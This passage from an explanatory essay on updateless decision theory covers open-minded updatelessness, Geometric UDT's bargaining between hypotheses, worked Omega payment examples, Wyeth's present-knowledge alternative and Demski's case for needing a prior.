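At first, Alice hasn't thought of reckless opponents, so she plans always to dare. Then her opponent dares, and it occurs to her that he might be reckless. If she ignores the new idea and carries out her plan, they crash. An open-minded Alice works out what weight she should have given reckless opponents before the game. If that weight is p, always daring was worth −10p, so she swerves if p is above 1/10.

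This differs from updating on his move. Under her plan, a normal opponent would have swerved, so Bayes' rule would make her certain that he was reckless, and she would swerve whatever p was. But if open-minded Alice settles on a weight of 5%, she dares and crashes, because the policy was worth −0.5 and swerving −1.

The drawback is that other people can exploit her. Suppose she would settle on a weight of 1/2. A normal opponent can foresee that if he dares, she will think of reckless drivers and swerve. So he dares, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that keeps its old plan whenever a revision would let others exploit it. They prefer the exploitable version, because always daring was worth −5 by her revised weights. Clifton adds that revising a prior this way only gives others a reason to tell an agent things it would have wanted to know from the beginning.

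There is also no settled rule for revising the weights. One proposal keeps the ratios between the old possibilities the same, but critics object that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about how the old ones compare. For open-minded agents that otherwise update as usual, Sterkenburg and de Heide show that one earlier proposal loses the standard guarantee of converging on the true hypothesis, and they offer another that preserves a version of it.

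Greater awareness does not remove Lizard World, and might introduce it to an agent that had never thought of it. To deal with Lizard World, an agent would have to change how it sets priors. Clifton says that the original idea included this kind of revision, through philosophical reflection on the principles for choosing a prior. Demski's LessWrong entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026) defines the approach more broadly, as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. The hard part is deciding which changes to allow. If an agent may lower the weight of any world that seems silly in light of what it has observed, it is close to updating in the ordinary way.

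### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* treats the choice of weights as a bargaining problem between the agent's hypotheses, with ordinary updating as the fallback. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback, excluding any policy that makes a hypothesis worse off. A commenter showed that this exclusion matters because the product of two losses is positive, so a policy that hurts two hypotheses could otherwise score well.

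In the nosy puppies and rainbows example, updating is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Making more rainbows would raise the first figure but lower the second, so the machine makes what people value. By its original weights, this policy is worth 95, five less than always making rainbows.

Demski calls those original weights the "honest" prior and calls the weights that would justify the bargain the "fair" prior. Here the honest prior is 1/2 for each hypothesis. The fair prior is 10/19 for puppies and 9/19 for rainbows, which gives a universe of puppies and a universe of rainbows the same expected value, since 10/19 × 90 = 9/19 × 100.

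In 2024 Demski sketched how bargaining could limit what an agent pays Omega. In the example, the agent has $500, Omega will visit five times, and the agent maximises the product of its final wealth after heads and its final wealth after tails.

| Times the agent pays | Final wealth after tails | Final wealth after heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
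| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice, but this calculation assumes that without a bargain it would end up with nothing either way. If it would instead update when there is no bargain, then on seeing heads it can refuse to pay and keep its $500. Any payment would leave it with less under the heads hypothesis, so it never pays. If heads and tails instead belong to a single hypothesis, the agent averages over them and pays all five times. Geometric UDT therefore replaces the question of what weights to use with the equally open question of where to divide the prior.

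Lizard World remains an awkward case for the rule. The fallback protects Earth from lizards that demand something worse than updating, but Demski's lizards reward updating itself. If Lizard World is a separate hypothesis, paying Omega leaves that world worse off than the fallback would, so the rule forbids paying, no matter how little weight Lizard World has.

A similar problem arises if two hypotheses have exactly opposite values. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the product is zero under every permitted policy, and the agent is indifferent between the fallback and changes that would benefit all the remaining hypotheses. In a very broad prior, every hypothesis may have an opposite, in which case no improvement on updating is possible. Demski suggests that it might have to be enough for a large coalition of hypotheses to agree.

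### Choosing policies by present knowledge

Wyeth's own alternative drops the fixed prior. The agent uses evidential decision theory to choose the best policy given everything it currently knows, and commits to it. An agent that expects to meet Omega will commit to paying, but one that first hears of the game after the coin has landed heads will refuse, as an evidential agent does in Nesov's original story. Wyeth thinks it is reasonable to ask for success only in problems the agent anticipated.

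He acknowledges that this approach could inherit UDT's problems. An agent that can modify itself from the moment it is created may make commitments while it knows almost nothing. He answers that giving a new agent this ability is unsafe under any decision theory, unless somebody can undo the changes and restart it. Later, the agent can at least use the mathematics it has learned each time it considers a commitment, so it is less likely to lock in an early error. He calls the scheme "highly heuristic and ramshackle" and accepts that a long series of self-modifications could produce a policy that nobody understands.

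### Why accept the need for a prior

Ordinary causal and evidential decision theory avoid all these choices, as Demski concedes in *Coherent Care*. They can recommend an action from the agent's present beliefs, values and options, plus some causal information for causal decision theory. UDT also needs a prior, which a description of the agent's present situation doesn't supply. For each suitable problem, a UDT agent whose prior matches the problem does best on average, but no single UDT agent does best on all of them. Demski considers this a minor drawback for agents that already have a prior, as Bayesians usually assume agents do, and a serious one for agents whose basic concepts change over time.

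He accepts this drawback because he thinks of an agent as a large collection of decisions with shared purposes, much as an animal's heart, teeth and skin all help to keep it alive. Good advice to such a collection shouldn't make its members work against one another. Refusing Omega seems to do that, because the version of the agent that sees heads saves $100 while the version that would have seen tails loses $10,000.

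The argument doesn't quite establish that the agent should pay. Demski suggests that one way to test for infighting is to check whether another set of choices would be better from the standpoint of every decision. Refusing Omega passes this test, because an agent that has seen heads and updated prefers to keep its money. Demski therefore allows that the answer may depend on what the agent is unsure about. If the agent wants good results only in the actual world, the coin toss helps determine what it cares about, and refusing is consistent with its purpose. If it is certain what it cares about, and this doesn't depend on the toss, it should pay. An agent would update on everything if every fact had some bearing on what it cares about.
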